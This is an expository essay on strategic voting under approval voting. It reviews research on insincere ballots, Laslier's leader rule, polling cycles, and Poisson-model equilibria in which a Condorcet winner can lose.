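Brams and Fishburn themselves gave an example in which a voter does best with a ballot that has a gap. Suppose every other voter belongs to one of two camps. The first likes W and X equally and approves both, and the second does the same with Y and Z. W and X therefore have equal totals before our voter's ballot is counted, and so do Y and Z. Our voter doesn't know which camp is larger, but expects it to be ahead by more than one vote.

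Suppose the voter's utilities are now 10, 7, 3 and 0, the two camps are equally likely to be the larger, and officials break ties by lot.

| Ballot | First camp larger | Second camp larger | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | W wins: 10 | Y and Z tie: 1.5 | 5.75 |
| W and X | W and X tie: 8.5 | Y and Z tie: 1.5 | 5 |
| W, X and Y | W and X tie: 8.5 | Y wins: 3 | 5.75 |
| W and Y | W wins: 10 | Y wins: 3 | 6.5 |

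The voter wants W to beat X in one contest and Y to beat Z in the other. Approving W and Y helps both. No sincere ballot can do this, because one that leaves out X to help W must also leave out Y. This result holds whatever the utilities and each camp's chances, as long as the voter ranks the candidates W, X, Y, Z and either camp could be ahead. The above-average ballot, W and X, breaks neither tie, so it has the same effect as abstaining.

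The example works because the voter doesn't know which camp is larger. If they knew the first camp was larger, approving W alone would do as well as approving W and Y, and if they knew the second was larger, approving W, X and Y would do as well. Endriss proved more generally, in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*, that a voter who knows all the other ballots always has a sincere ballot that does at least as well as any insincere one. This holds for any number of candidates if ties are broken by lot and the voter wants the highest expected utility.

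The proof considers two options for the voter. The first is to decide the election for one of the leaders. The voter should then choose their favourite leader, and can also approve everyone they like better without changing the result. The second is to approve none of the leaders and bring candidates who are one vote behind into the tie. This helps only if those candidates are better than the average of the leaders, so the voter should again approve everyone above a certain level and nobody below it.

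Endriss also used a computer to check all 65 possible positions in a four-candidate race, this time with only minimal assumptions about how voters feel about ties. A ballot with a gap could be best in only one position, where X and Z are tied for the lead and W and Y are one vote behind. Approving W and Y then creates a four-way tie. The voter could instead elect X by approving W and X, or create a three-way tie among W, X and Z by approving W alone.

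Even this exception disappears if officials break ties by drawing lots. The four-way tie is better than the three-way tie only if Y is worth more than the average of W, X and Z. The four-way tie is better than electing X only if X is worth less than the average of W, Y and Z. Together, these conditions would make Y better than X, which contradicts the voter's ranking.

A ballot with a gap is therefore best only under a rather special form of uncertainty. Take the same utilities of 10, 7, 3 and 0, let W–X and Y–Z ties be equally likely, and give each of the other four possible ties some smaller chance. By the expected-gain formula, the voter should approve W and Y as long as each of those four ties is less than 3/11 (about 27%) as likely as a W–X tie. Above that threshold, a voter who approves X can expect to gain more from X beating Y or Z than to lose from X beating W. Approving Y brings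 an expected loss above the same threshold, so the best ballot is W and X, with no gap.

### Insincere ballots in equilibrium

In the two-camp example, only one voter is thinking strategically. But De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2006) constructed an election with three voters and four candidates in which insincere ballots persist even when all the voters respond to one another.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
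|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's utility | 1000 | 867 | 866 | 0 |
| Voter 2's utility | 115 | 1000 | 0 | 35 |
| Voter 3's utility | 0 | 35 | 115 | 1000 |

In equilibrium, Voter 1 approves W and Y and skips X. Voter 2 always approves X and adds W three times out of four. Voter 3 always approves Z and adds Y three times out of four. Voter 1 can't predict whether Voter 2 will add W or Voter 3 will add Y, and a ballot with a gap can be best only under such uncertainty.

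Approving Y hurts Voter 1 when the other two voters both approve their second choices, because it turns an outright win for W into a tie between W and Y. But when Voter 2 approves only X and Voter 3 approves both Y and Z, it elects Y and prevents a four-way tie that Z might win. The gains slightly outweigh the losses, since Voter 1 expects a utility of 917.39 from approving W and Y, compared with 917.01 for W alone, 916.88 for W and X, and 904.13 for W, X and Y.

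X, the Condorcet winner, wins with a probability of only 1/64. W and the Condorcet loser, Y, each win with a probability of 31/64. Under plurality voting with the same preferences, there is only one stable set of equilibria, and X always wins in it.

If one candidate is three votes ahead, no single voter can change the result, so almost any set of ballots counts as an ordinary equilibrium. Game theorists therefore use stricter tests, called refinements, such as requiring an equilibrium to survive small mistakes by the voters. The equilibrium in which Voter 1 skips X passes some of the most demanding of these tests. A similar equilibrium exists after any slight change in the utilities, so the example doesn't depend on their exact values.

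Still, Voter 1 gains less than 0.4 on a scale of 1,000 by voting insincerely, and regards X and Y as practically equal. The three researchers extend the example to any odd number of voters by adding pairs of voters in which one approves W and X and the other approves Y and Z. Each pair adds one approval to every candidate's total, so the original three voters still decide the outcome. The example disproves the claim that strategic voters must be sincere in equilibrium, but it gives no reason to think that insincere ballots would be common or that voters would gain much from them.

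The same researchers also show that sincere ballots can leave the Condorcet winner with no votes. In another election with three voters and four candidates, each voter has a different favourite, worth 10 to them, and all three have the same second choice, worth 3. The remaining candidates are worth 1 or 0. The shared second choice would beat each of the others head to head by two votes to one. But if the voters rule out ballots that can never be their best, and then keep doing so on the assumption that the others have done the same, each ends up approving only their favourite, and the three favourites tie.

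This is a weaker objection to approval voting than it sounds, because each voter expects 11/3, or about 3.67, from the three-way tie and would get only 3 from the Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner also has the lowest total utility of the four candidates.

The result in another of their examples is harder to defend. Six voters choose among three candidates, A, B and C. Two voters have utilities of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C respectively, two have 0, 3 and 1, and two have 0, 1 and 3. B is both the Condorcet winner and the utilitarian winner, while A comes last by both standards. The same process of elimination again leaves everyone approving only their favourite, so A is as likely to win as B. All six ballots are sincere, as they must be with three candidates, so sincere voting does not guarantee a good result.

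### Sincerity in large electorates

Public elections are large, and nobody knows exactly how many people will vote. *Sincere Scoring Rules* (Núñez, 2010) models this uncertainty as a Poisson game, in which the number of voters is random. In this model, with three candidates, approval voting is the only scoring rule (a voting method that adds up points) that always leads strategic voters to vote sincerely. With more than three candidates, strategic voters can vote insincerely even under approval voting.

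Núñez (2014), in *The strategic sincerity of Approval voting*, found two reasons for such failures. First, when a candidate gets no votes, a voter may skip that candidate and approve someone they like less. Núñez gives conditions on the strength of voters' preferences that rule this out. Second, a voter may skip a candidate who does have support. This can follow from the voter's ranking alone, regardless of how strong their preferences are, and Núñez attributes it to correlation between the candidates' totals.

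The two-camp example is an extreme case of such correlation. The same people approve both W and X, so the two always have the same total, however many of their supporters vote. *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier 2006) instead models the uncertainty as small errors in recording votes, which affect each candidate independently. In that model, every strategic voter's best ballot is sincere if the electorate is large enough and no two candidates have the same expected total. With four or more candidates, then, whether strategic voters are sincere depends not only on the size of the electorate but also on whether the candidates' totals rise and fall together, as they may when two candidates of the same party share most of their supporters.

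## What happens when every approval voter responds to the polls?

A voter's best ballot depends on the candidates' chances, which depend on how everyone else votes. When all voters respond to the same poll, their new ballots change the standings, and the poll goes out of date. To predict the result, a theorist needs to find a point at which voters would stop changing their ballots.

The standard tool for studying voters who all respond to the polls is Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own ballot. It predicts almost nothing in elections, because a single voter can't overturn a lead of three votes. That voter can at most take one vote from the leader and give one to a rival. Any set of ballots that produces such a lead is therefore an equilibrium, even if the ballots are foolish.

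Of the 100 voters in the first section, 40 rank the candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, A, C. A wins if they all cast bullet votes, and B wins if they all approve two candidates. Both results are equilibria because no single voter can change either. C wins in another equilibrium, where all 100 voters approve only C, but that equilibrium disappears if voters never approve their last choice.

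An equilibrium passes a stricter test if no group of voters could gain by changing their ballots together. A's victory fails this test because the 60 voters who prefer B to A can all approve B and not A, so B wins 60 to 40. Laslier and Sanver explain that only a candidate who loses to nobody head-to-head can win in an equilibrium that passes. But the test assumes that large groups can coordinate, and no equilibrium passes if every candidate loses to someone head-to-head.

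### Beliefs that come true

The large-election model from the second section (Myerson and Weber, *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, 1993) requires no such coordination. Each voter casts the best ballot given their beliefs about which pairs of candidates are likely to contend for first place. A voting equilibrium is a result that confirms those beliefs. These equilibria always exist, but they can differ greatly between voting methods.

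Under plurality, the 100 voters can confirm any of three beliefs about which two candidates are in contention. If they expect a race between A and C, B's supporters vote for A, who wins by 65 to 35. B gets no votes, which seems to confirm that B had no chance, but A wins only because voters shared that belief. If they expect a race between A and B, C's supporters vote for B, who wins by 60 to 40. B also wins if they expect a race between B and C.

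Under approval voting, the same belief undermines itself, because C's supporters can approve B to help stop A while still approving C. The outcome depends on exactly how each voter would respond to a poll.

### The leader rule

Laslier (2009), in *The Leader rule*, gives a simple answer. A voter who has seen a poll should:

- approve everyone they prefer to the expected winner, or leader;
- approve the leader only if they prefer the leader to the expected runner-up;
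- approve nobody else.

*The Leader Rule in Approval Voting*, a blog post by eigentaylor, applies the rule to the 2000 US presidential election, treated as a national popular vote. A voter who ranked the candidates Nader, Gore, Bush would approve Nader and Gore whether Gore or Bush was leading. A voter who ranked them Gore, Nader, Bush would approve only Gore if Gore was leading, but both Gore and Nader if Bush was leading.

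The computer scientist Rob LeGrand had already found the same rule. *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting* (LeGrand, 2008) calls it Strategy A and traces it to a message LeGrand sent to an election-methods mailing list in May 2002.

Laslier derives the rule from the previous section's model of recording errors, in which every vote has the same small chance of going missing. Laslier calls these errors the "Florida tremble", after the disputed count of 2000. The errors don't favour any candidate, but they give every pair of candidates some chance of a tie. If the uncertainty came from turnout instead, the errors in different candidates' totals would be correlated.

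The most likely tie for first place is between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose that voters cast 600 votes for the leader, 500 for the runner-up and 400 for a third candidate. This model allows votes to be lost but not added, so the third candidate can reach first place only if the other two both fall to about 400. For the third candidate to tie with the leader, the runner-up must fall below that level, and for a tie with the runner-up, the leader must. The runner-up would need to lose fewer votes than the leader, so the third candidate is more likely to tie with the leader.

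Laslier argues that this holds for every candidate, and that in a large enough electorate a candidate's tie with the leader is so much more likely than their other ties that the voter can ignore the others. The expected-gain formula from the second section then reduces to one comparison per candidate. Supporting a candidate other than the leader helps if the voter prefers that candidate to the leader, and hurts otherwise. Supporting the leader helps if the voter prefers the leader to the runner-up. If the voter is never indifferent between two candidates, every comparison has a definite answer, so there is only one best ballot, and the voter needs only a ranking of the candidates to find it. This ballot is also sincere, because the line between approved and unapproved candidates falls just above or just below the leader.

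### A weak step in the derivation

The argument is sound for the two front-runners but much weaker for the other candidates. With totals of 600, 500 and 400, the third candidate is only about twice as likely to tie with the leader alone as with the runner-up alone, and this ratio hardly changes as the electorate grows.

Three-way ties are a bigger problem. Laslier's 2006 paper leaves the proof that they are negligible to the reader, but in this example they are not negligible. A three-way tie at 400 votes requires the runner-up to lose 100 votes, while a tie at 400 between only the leader and the third candidate requires the runner-up to lose at least 101. If 1% of votes go unrecorded, the three-way tie is roughly 25 times as likely as the two-way tie, and a larger electorate doesn't help. In a three-way tie, a voter who likes the runner-up best can lose by also approving the third candidate.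 The 2009 article assumes that voters judge the relative likelihood of pairwise ties. The rule is therefore best understood as good advice for voters who think about one pair at a time.

LeGrand compares Strategy A with the more familiar advice to approve the front-runner you prefer and everyone you like better. With three candidates, the two rules disagree only for voters who rank the runner-up first, the third candidate second and the leader last, so only these voters might do better by switching rules. Under the familiar advice, they approve only the runner-up, while under Strategy A they also approve the third candidate.

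To compare the two ballots, LeGrand borrows a rough formula from Samuel Merrill, in which each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to the square of their current total. Suppose the leader has 12 votes and is worth 0 to the voter, the runner-up has 9 and is worth 1, and the third candidate has 8. Also approving the third candidate is worthwhile only if that candidate is worth more than about 0.41. Replacing the square with a higher power makes the leader a stronger favourite and moves this threshold towards zero. The leader rule therefore works best when the polls make it clear who is ahead.

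### Why a stable result elects the Condorcet winner

Suppose all voters follow the leader rule and the result matches the poll they responded to, with no tie for first or second place. The winner must then be the Condorcet winner:

1. Everyone approves exactly one of the leader and the runner-up, whichever they prefer. The two candidates' approvals therefore add up to 100% of the voters.
2. The leader finishes ahead, so more than half the voters approve the leader. These are the voters who prefer the leader to the runner-up.
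3. Any other candidate gets approvals only from voters who prefer that candidate to the leader. Since the candidate finishes behind the runner-up, these voters are fewer than half.
4. A majority therefore prefers the leader to each of the other candidates.

Conversely, if voters expect a Condorcet winner to win, more than half of them approve that candidate, and fewer than half approve any rival. The Condorcet winner therefore wins, as expected. The runner-up is the rival who does best head-to-head against the winner. If no rivals tie for best, this is the only equilibrium.

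If there is no Condorcet winner, a majority prefers another candidate to whichever one the polls show leading. More than half the voters then approve that other candidate, so no equilibrium can exist without an exact tie. Laslier therefore doesn't claim that approval voting resolves majority cycles.

In the electorate of 100, B is the Condorcet winner but has the fewest first choices. Suppose voters name only their favourite in the first poll, and everyone then follows the leader rule.

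| Poll | A | B | C | Leader and runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (favourites) | 40 | 25 | 35 | A, C |
| Second | 65 | 60 | 35 | A, B |
| Third | 40 | 60 | 35 | B, A |
| Fourth | 40 | 60 | 35 | B, A |

After the first poll, A's supporters approve only A. C's supporters approve C and B, since they prefer both to A. B's supporters approve B and also A, because they would rather have A than C. The second poll shows that B is A's main rival, so B's supporters stop approving A, who falls from 65 to 40, and B takes the lead. A's supporters have no reason to add B, and C's supporters still need B to keep A out, so nobody changes their ballot again.

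### Do voters get there?

The proof shows where the process can stop, but not that it will stop. LeGrand at first believed it always would. In *Approval Strategy A*, a message to the same mailing list, Gamble quotes LeGrand's claim that the strategy "always homes in on the Condorcet winner when one exists". LeGrand had simulated more than 15,000 elections with 25 candidates without finding an exception.

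Gamble replied with an example of 1,000 voters in which C would beat A by 501 to 419 and B by 377 to 243. In the first poll, everyone approved all the candidates they ranked, and B led C by 594 to 510. After one round of Strategy A, candidate A led the second poll with 430 approvals. LeGrand answered that the voters needed more rounds to find the equilibrium, so Gamble worked through them. B led the third poll with 566 approvals, and A led the fourth with 430 again. The lead kept alternating between A and B without C ever leading.

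Gamble's example depends on incomplete rankings. A's 380 most loyal supporters ranked nobody else, so they never approved C to keep B out. Kloeckner (2022), in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*, proves that no such example exists with three candidates if every voter has a complete ranking and there are no exact ties.

The reason is that, after the first poll, the Condorcet winner always gets approvals from more than half the voters. That majority prefers them to the runner-up if they are leading, and to the leader if they are not. Another candidate can stay ahead only by getting an even larger majority. With three candidates, the rival who loses head-to-head to both others can never get a majority after the first poll. The stronger rival can lead the second poll, but the Condorcet winner will then be in second place, so the rival's approvals will fall below half in the next poll. The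 Condorcet winner therefore leads by the third poll at the latest, as B does in the example above.

With four candidates, the other three can keep overtaking one another. *The Leader Rule in Approval Voting* includes this example, which LeGrand constructed:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 21 | B, C, A, D |
| 18 | C, B, A, D |
| 17 | A, B, D, C |
| 17 | A, D, C, B |
| 14 | D, C, A, B |
| 13 | D, B, C, A |

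B is the Condorcet winner, but only just, with head-to-head victories of 52 to 48 over A, 51 to 49 over C and 56 to 44 over D. The other three candidates form a cycle with much larger majorities. A beats D by 73 to 27, D beats C by 61 to 39, and C beats A by 66 to 34. If a poll shows D leading and B second, the leader rule produces these results:

| Expected leader and runner-up | A | B | C | D | Winner |
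|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, B | 73 | 56 | 39 | 44 | A |
| A, B | 48 | 52 | 66 | 27 | C |
| C, B | 34 | 51 | 49 | 61 | D |

The last result puts D in first place and B in second, so the cycle begins again. B has a majority every time but always finishes second, because the current leader loses to another candidate by more than to B. B leads only if it starts in the lead. The cycle can also arise from an ordinary starting point. If the first poll asks for favourites, A leads D by 34 to 27, and the voters enter the cycle within a few polls.

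*The Leader Rule in Approval Voting* largely accepts such a result. If voters expect D to win and A wins with 73 approvals, most of them prefer the actual winner to the expected one, and nobody can see that further polls would have changed the result. This is a fair account of how the result would look to voters, but A's 73 approvals come from a comparison with D, who was never going to win. The same voters prefer C to A by 66 to 34. C would have won if they had seen one more poll, so the winner depends on how many polls were published before the election.

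Brams and Fishburn had already found polling cycles under approval voting, but Kloeckner notes that some of their voters had to switch to a different rule partway through. Kloeckner's voters follow the leader rule throughout. Kloeckner gives a four-candidate example in which the Condorcet winner again always finishes second and more than two thirds of the possible starting polls lead into the cycle. Kloeckner also constructs cycles for plurality, IRV and methods that elect the Condorcet winner whenever the submitted rankings show one, so approval voting is not unusual in having them.

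### How common are the cycles?

Kloeckner simulated elections with six candidates and 20 groups of voters. In some simulations the rankings were random, and in others voters preferred candidates who were closer to them on one or more political dimensions. Kloeckner generated 100,000 sets of preferences with each method and looked for bad outcomes, meaning a cycle or equilibrium in which someone other than the Condorcet winner wins at least some of the time. The table shows how often bad outcomes existed in elections that had a Condorcet winner.

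| Preferences | Everyone follows the leader rule | Voters refuse to go below a personal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| One dimension | 0% | 15% |
| Two dimensions | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| Three dimensions | 0.2% | 6.0% |

These figures count every election where a bad outcome is possible, even if few starting polls lead to it, so they overstate how often voters would end up in one. But bad outcomes were generally more common with more candidates. With eight candidates and random rankings, the figure for the leader rule rose to 2.0%.

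The zero for one dimension is expected, because Kloeckner proves that the leader rule always reaches the Condorcet winner if voters and candidates all lie on a single line and voters prefer whoever is closest. Until the Condorcet winner leads, each poll produces either a new leader who is closer to that candidate's position, or the same leader and a closer runner-up.

In the last column, each voter has a limit and never approves anyone below it, whatever the polls show. The one-dimensional elections do worst in this column. Voters may keep to such a limit out of stubbornness or for strategic reasons. The leader rule is meant to be the best response for one voter who takes everyone else's ballots as given, but a group of like-minded voters who refuse to approve a Condorcet winner they dislike may get someone they prefer. The good results in the middle column therefore depend on voters being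 willing to approve any candidate they prefer to the leader, however little they like that candidate.

### When only some voters respond

In all these cycles, every voter reacts to every poll. Kloeckner proves that any cycle that doesn't depend on ties still occurs if a small enough share of voters fails to react.

One of Kloeckner's examples, scaled up to 1,200 voters, shows how much this share matters. 300 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, 300 rank them B, A, C, 500 always approve only C, and 100 always approve only A. If the first two groups approve both A and B, A gets 700 votes, B 600 and C 500. C now seems unlikely to win, so voters in those two groups switch to approving only their favorite. C then wins with 500 votes to A's 400 and B's 300, although 700 voters rank C last or joint last. After seeing that result, the two groups go back to approving both A and B, and the cycle repeats.

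Kloeckner shows that the cycle continues if only 85% of voters update after each poll. The first update then leaves A with 445 and B with 345, so C still takes the lead with 500. But if only half update, A falls to 550 and B to 450, so A stays ahead of C. B's supporters now have a reason to keep approving A, while A's supporters have no reason to approve B. The totals settle at 700 for A, 500 for C and 300 for B, so A, the Condorcet winner, is elected.

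Slow updating also ends LeGrand's four-candidate cycle. If voters start from the result in which A has 73 approvals, and a random quarter of each group updates after every poll, the totals of A, C and D rise and fall less sharply while B stays above 50. B takes the lead in the ninth new poll, with about 53 approvals to D's 50, and never loses it. If 85% update each time, the original cycle continues.

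Most research on repeated voting assumes that voters update one at a time, each after seeing the latest totals. Kloeckner thinks this suits some small groups, but not large elections, where a handful of polls reach millions of people at once. Not all of those people will change their minds after every poll, though, and these examples suggest that voters who are slow to react can help the others find the Condorcet winner.

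## Does strategic approval voting still elect the majority's choice when turnout is uncertain?

Laslier derived the leader rule from recording errors that affect each candidate's total separately. In most elections, turnout is a larger source of uncertainty. A voter who stays home takes an approval away from every candidate they would have supported, so candidates who share many supporters gain and lose votes together. Roger Myerson's Poisson model includes this effect, and in it the leader rule is no longer always the best strategy. A Condorcet winner can also lose in equilibrium, even with only three candidates, though this almost never happens in simulations.

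### A random number of voters

The number of voters in the model follows a Poisson distribution with mean n. Turnout typically differs from n by about the square root of n, or about 100 voters if n is 10,000. The probability of holding each possible set of preferences is known and is the same for every voter. Everyone therefore knows the expected share of each kind of ballot, but not the exact numbers.

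The number of ballots of each kind varies independently of the others, so an unexpectedly large number of ballots for A alone doesn't help predict how many people will approve both B and C. A ballot that approves both B and C adds a vote to each total and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so whether they tie depends only on the ballots that approve exactly one of them.

Suppose the expected number of ballots that approve B but not C is λ₁n, and the expected number that approve C but not B is λ₂n. In a large electorate, the probability of a tie between B and C shrinks roughly in proportion to

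e^(−(√λ₁ − √λ₂)² × n)

The number that multiplies n in the exponent, −(√λ₁ − √λ₂)², is the magnitude of the tie. More generally, the magnitude of an event with probability P is the limit of log(P)/n as n grows. Magnitudes are never positive, and the more negative an event's magnitude is, the faster its probability shrinks. If one tie has a higher magnitude than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows without limit, so voters in a large enough electorate can ignore the less likely tie.

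If the third candidate would usually be ahead when the other two are level, those two can tie for first place only if the third does unusually badly. The magnitude of their tie is then the same as that of a three-way tie.

### Two examples in favour of approval voting

*Comparison of scoring rules in Poisson voting games* (Myerson, 2002) uses the model to compare several voting methods, including approval, plurality and anti-plurality. Under anti-plurality with three candidates, each voter must support two, which amounts to voting against one.

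In one of Myerson's examples, everyone ranks C first, but half the voters prefer A to B and the other half prefer B to A. Under plurality, if voters expect a race between A and B, they all vote for A or B, and C gets no votes. Under approval voting, every strategic voter approves C. Nobody approves their last choice, so neither A nor B can match C's total, and C always wins.

In another example, half the voters rank A first, half rank B first, and everyone ranks C last. A second choice is worth two thirds as much as a favourite. Under approval voting, C gets no votes. Under anti-plurality, if all voters voted against their favourite's main rival, nobody would vote against C, and C would win. Some voters must therefore vote against C instead, and Myerson found an equilibrium in which the three candidates have almost equal support. Even with nine million expected voters, C has about a 4.4%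 chance of winning.

These are easy cases for approval voting, because everyone agrees on who is best or worst.

### A majority favourite who loses

Núñez (2010), in *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting*, constructed a three-candidate example in which more than half the voters rank the same candidate first, but that candidate loses in equilibrium. In a chapter of Laslier and Sanver's handbook, Núñez explains that voters expect the most likely tie for first place to be between the other two candidates. Most voters in the majority therefore approve their second choice as well as their favourite, and the second choice wins.

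*Voter coordination in elections* (Durand, Macé and Núñez, 2023) gives an example that works in much the same way. The numbers are percentages of the expected electorate.

| Voters | Ranking | Ballot in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | A, B, C | A |
| 1 | A, C, B | A and C |
| 8 | B, A, C | B |
| 8 | B, C, A | B |
| 2 | C, A, B | A and C |
| 48 | C, B, A | B and C |

C is the Condorcet winner, beating A 58 to 42 and B 51 to 49 in head-to-head contests. But B wins the election with 64 approvals, to 51 for C and 36 for A.

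B wins because 48 of C's 50 supporters also approve B. They do so to stop A, who is expected to finish last. This looks foolish, but the magnitudes justify it:

| Tie for first place | What must happen | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A rises from 36 to 48, and B falls from 64 to 48 | −0.040 |
| B and C | Ballots for B without C fall from 16 to 7, and ballots for C without B rise from 3 to 7 | −0.051 |
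| A and C | A catches C, and B loses its lead over both | −0.065 |

B leads A by 28 points and C by only 13, but a tie between A and B is much more likely than one between B and C. Of the 100 ballots, 48 approve both B and C, so they can't help C catch up. For C to catch B, the ballots that approve B but not C would have to fall by more than half, and those that approve C but not B would have to more than double. For A to catch B, A's ballots need only rise by a third and B's fall by a quarter. With 1,000 expected voters, a tie between A and B is about 35,000 times as likely as one between B and C. With 2,000, it is about three billion times as likely.

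The voters who rank C, B, A therefore care most about the A–B tie, so they approve B. Those who rank C second consider the other two ties, and B–C is the more likely of these. The voter who ranks A, C, B approves C to help C beat B, while those who rank B, C, A don't approve C because C might beat B. Everyone's ballot is a best reply, and together the ballots produce the expected result.

C is the first choice of exactly half the voters in this example. If one of the eight voters who rank B, C, A ranks C, B, A instead, C becomes the first choice of 51 voters. The same two pairs remain the most likely to tie, in the same order, and C still loses to B, 64 to 52.

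Under the leader rule, C would win. Voters who rank C, B, A would see B leading and C second, so they would approve only C. C would then beat B by 51 to 49 and remain ahead in later polls.

### How believable is this equilibrium?

If all 48 of C's supporters stopped approving B together, B's total would fall to 16 and C would win. The equilibrium holds only because each of them decides alone, expecting the others to keep approving B.

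The model also assumes that voters know the expected share of each kind of ballot exactly, so they are uncertain only about who turns out. With 1,000 expected voters, the A–B tie that worries C's supporters has a probability of about one in 18 quintillion (18 followed by 18 zeros). Any realistic doubt about the poll's accuracy would matter far more. A polling error large enough to hide a close race between B and C is probably more likely than one large enough to hide a close race between B and A.

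Núñez later expressed similar doubts about the 2010 example. In *Who Wins and Loses Under Approval Voting?*, Courtin and Núñez (2021) find the idea that voters would expect the closest race to be between the candidates in first and third place hard to reconcile with experimental evidence. They return to the assumption that a candidate with a higher expected total is much more likely to be in a tie for first place, and defend it as a description of how voters think.

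On that assumption, they show that the result depends on how many candidates are "viable". A candidate is not viable if the voters who rank some rival first outnumber those who don't rank the candidate last. If at most two candidates are viable, only the Condorcet winner can win in equilibrium, except in special cases where groups of voters are exactly equal in size. In the example above, A is not viable, because 50 voters rank C first and only 44 don't rank A last. C therefore must win under Courtin and Núñez's assumption, although the same preferences allow B to win in the Poisson model. If three or more candidates are viable, there can also be equilibria in which they all tie.

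### When the strength of a preference matters

Durand and colleagues studied three-candidate elections in general, assuming that every voter is strategic. They set the utility of each voter's favourite at 1 and that of their last choice at 0, so the second choice has a utility u between 0 and 1. A voter's only decision is whether to approve their second choice as well, which is worthwhile if u is above a threshold that depends on the probabilities of the possible ties.

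If three-way ties are negligible, the expected-gain formula from the second section gives the threshold as

p(1,2) / [p(1,2) + p(2,3)]

Here p(1,2) is the chance of a tie between the voter's first and second choices, and p(2,3) is the chance of a tie between the second and third. Three-way ties move the threshold towards one half, because in such a tie the voter gains by helping the second choice win only if that candidate is better than the average of the three.

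As the expected electorate grows, the threshold approaches a limit. If a tie between the voter's first two choices has the higher magnitude, the limit is 1, and the voter approves only the favourite. If a tie between the last two choices has the higher magnitude, the limit is 0, and the voter approves two candidates. A limit between 0 and 1 is possible only if the two magnitudes are equal.

In almost every situation, one pair of candidates is the most likely to tie. If that pair is A and B, every voter approves whichever of the two they prefer and not the other. Only voters who rank C second must still choose whether to approve C. Durand and colleagues call an equilibrium "ordinal" if these voters' rankings determine that choice, as in the example where C loses, and "cardinal" if some of these voters approve C only when they like C enough.

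A cardinal equilibrium requires the A–C and B–C ties to have the same magnitude. This condition is easily met. Suppose 40% of voters approve only A, 40% only B and 20% only C. If A and C tie, each most likely gets votes equal to about 28% of the expected electorate, the square root of 0.4 × 0.2. But B is still expected to get 40%, so A and C can tie for first place only if B gets fewer votes than expected. In practice, this means a three-way tie. The same is true of a tie between B and C, so both have the magnitude of a three-way tie. The two magnitudes stay equal if the percentages change slightly.

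Three-way ties are thus essential to the model, whereas the leader rule assumes they are negligible. *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, considers only equilibria in which voters would keep the same ballots if the expected shares changed slightly. It proves that all such equilibria violate the leader rule's assumptions about which ties are likely. The strange beliefs in the example where C loses are therefore normal for the Poisson model, and they also occur in equilibria where the Condorcet winner wins.

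### How rare are the bad equilibria?

Durand and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner wins in at least one equilibrium under approval voting. In this equilibrium, the most likely tie is between the Condorcet winner and the rival who does best against them head-to-head. The proof assumes that each of the six possible rankings has some supporters and that the strength of voters' preferences varies continuously. Núñez had earlier found a three-candidate election in which the Condorcet winner loses in every equilibrium, so that election must violate at least one of these assumptions.

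They also prove that the Condorcet winner wins in every cardinal equilibrium if u has the same distribution for all six rankings and that distribution is symmetric around one half, so only ordinal equilibria can then elect someone else. To see how often this happens, they generated 10,000 electorates with random shares for the six rankings. Of those with a Condorcet winner, 29.4% had an ordinal equilibrium, but only 0.1% had one in which the Condorcet winner lost.

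Bad equilibria are more common when politics follows a left–right spectrum. With three candidates, this means the centrist is never anyone's last choice. Ordinal equilibria in which the Condorcet winner loses existed in 5.9% of such electorates, and in 13.0% of those that contained only three rankings, each with a different favourite. Kloeckner found the opposite for the leader rule, under which voters on a left–right spectrum always elected the Condorcet winner.

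On a left–right spectrum, the winner of a bad equilibrium is always the centrist, a compromise candidate whom a minority of at least 38% of voters prefers to the Condorcet winner. B, who wins the example above, comes close to this description because only three voters rank B last.

### A simulated campaign

An equilibrium may exist without voters ever reaching it, so Durand and colleagues also simulated campaigns with up to 1,000 polls. Each campaign begins with a random poll, which need not reflect what voters want. After each new poll, some voters switch to their best ballot, judging the candidates' chances from an average of past polls that gives recent ones more weight. The share of voters who respond falls gradually, from 91% at the second step to about 14% at the last. If the campaign never settles, its result is an average over the candidates who lead at different times, with more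 weight on later polls.

The researchers ran 10,000 campaigns for each method. In the main simulations, the shares of the six rankings were random and u was spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows how often each method elected the Condorcet winner when there was one, first in the main simulations and then with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumptions | Approval | Plurality | Anti-plurality |
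|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulations | 99.96% | 66.1% | 49.5% |
| First poll follows voters' preferences | 99.999% | 96.8% | 48.9% |
| All voters respond to every poll | 99.8% | 66.7% | 10.3% |
| Left–right spectrum | 99.2% | 66.1% | 74.7% |
| Second choices all worth about 0.1 | 98.5% | 66.5% | 49.3% |
| Second choices all worth about 0.9 | 98.5% | 66.0% | 49.0% |

Plurality does poorly in the main simulations largely because the first poll is random. Voters who respond to it vote only for one of the two candidates most likely to tie, so the third can never recover. A random poll shuts out the Condorcet winner a third of the time, so plurality elects that candidate in about two thirds of cases. If voters instead name their favourites in the first poll, plurality elects the Condorcet winner 96.8% of the time, and approval voting's lead shrinks to about three percentage points.

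Durand and colleagues defend the random start because early polls can be misleading. Voters may change their minds during the campaign, someone may use polls to promote a candidate, and early primaries may take place in unrepresentative areas. This is reasonable, but few first polls are likely to be completely unrelated to what voters want. The simulations are therefore better evidence that approval voting can recover from a misleading poll than they are that plurality usually fails a third of the time.

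Anti-plurality did badly because its campaigns never stabilized. Once two candidates seem to be the main contenders, each voter votes against one of them, and the third candidate overtakes both. In simulated campaigns of Myerson's example, the candidate whom everyone ranks last won about 70% of the time.

### What the winning ballots looked like

In the simulations, 68.1% of voters approved only one candidate. Of all voters, 47.2% had a threshold of 1 and would have approved only their favourite however much they liked their second choice. Another 18.5% had a threshold of 0 and approved two candidates regardless. For the remaining 34.3%, the decision depended on the strength of their preferences, which would never matter under the leader rule.

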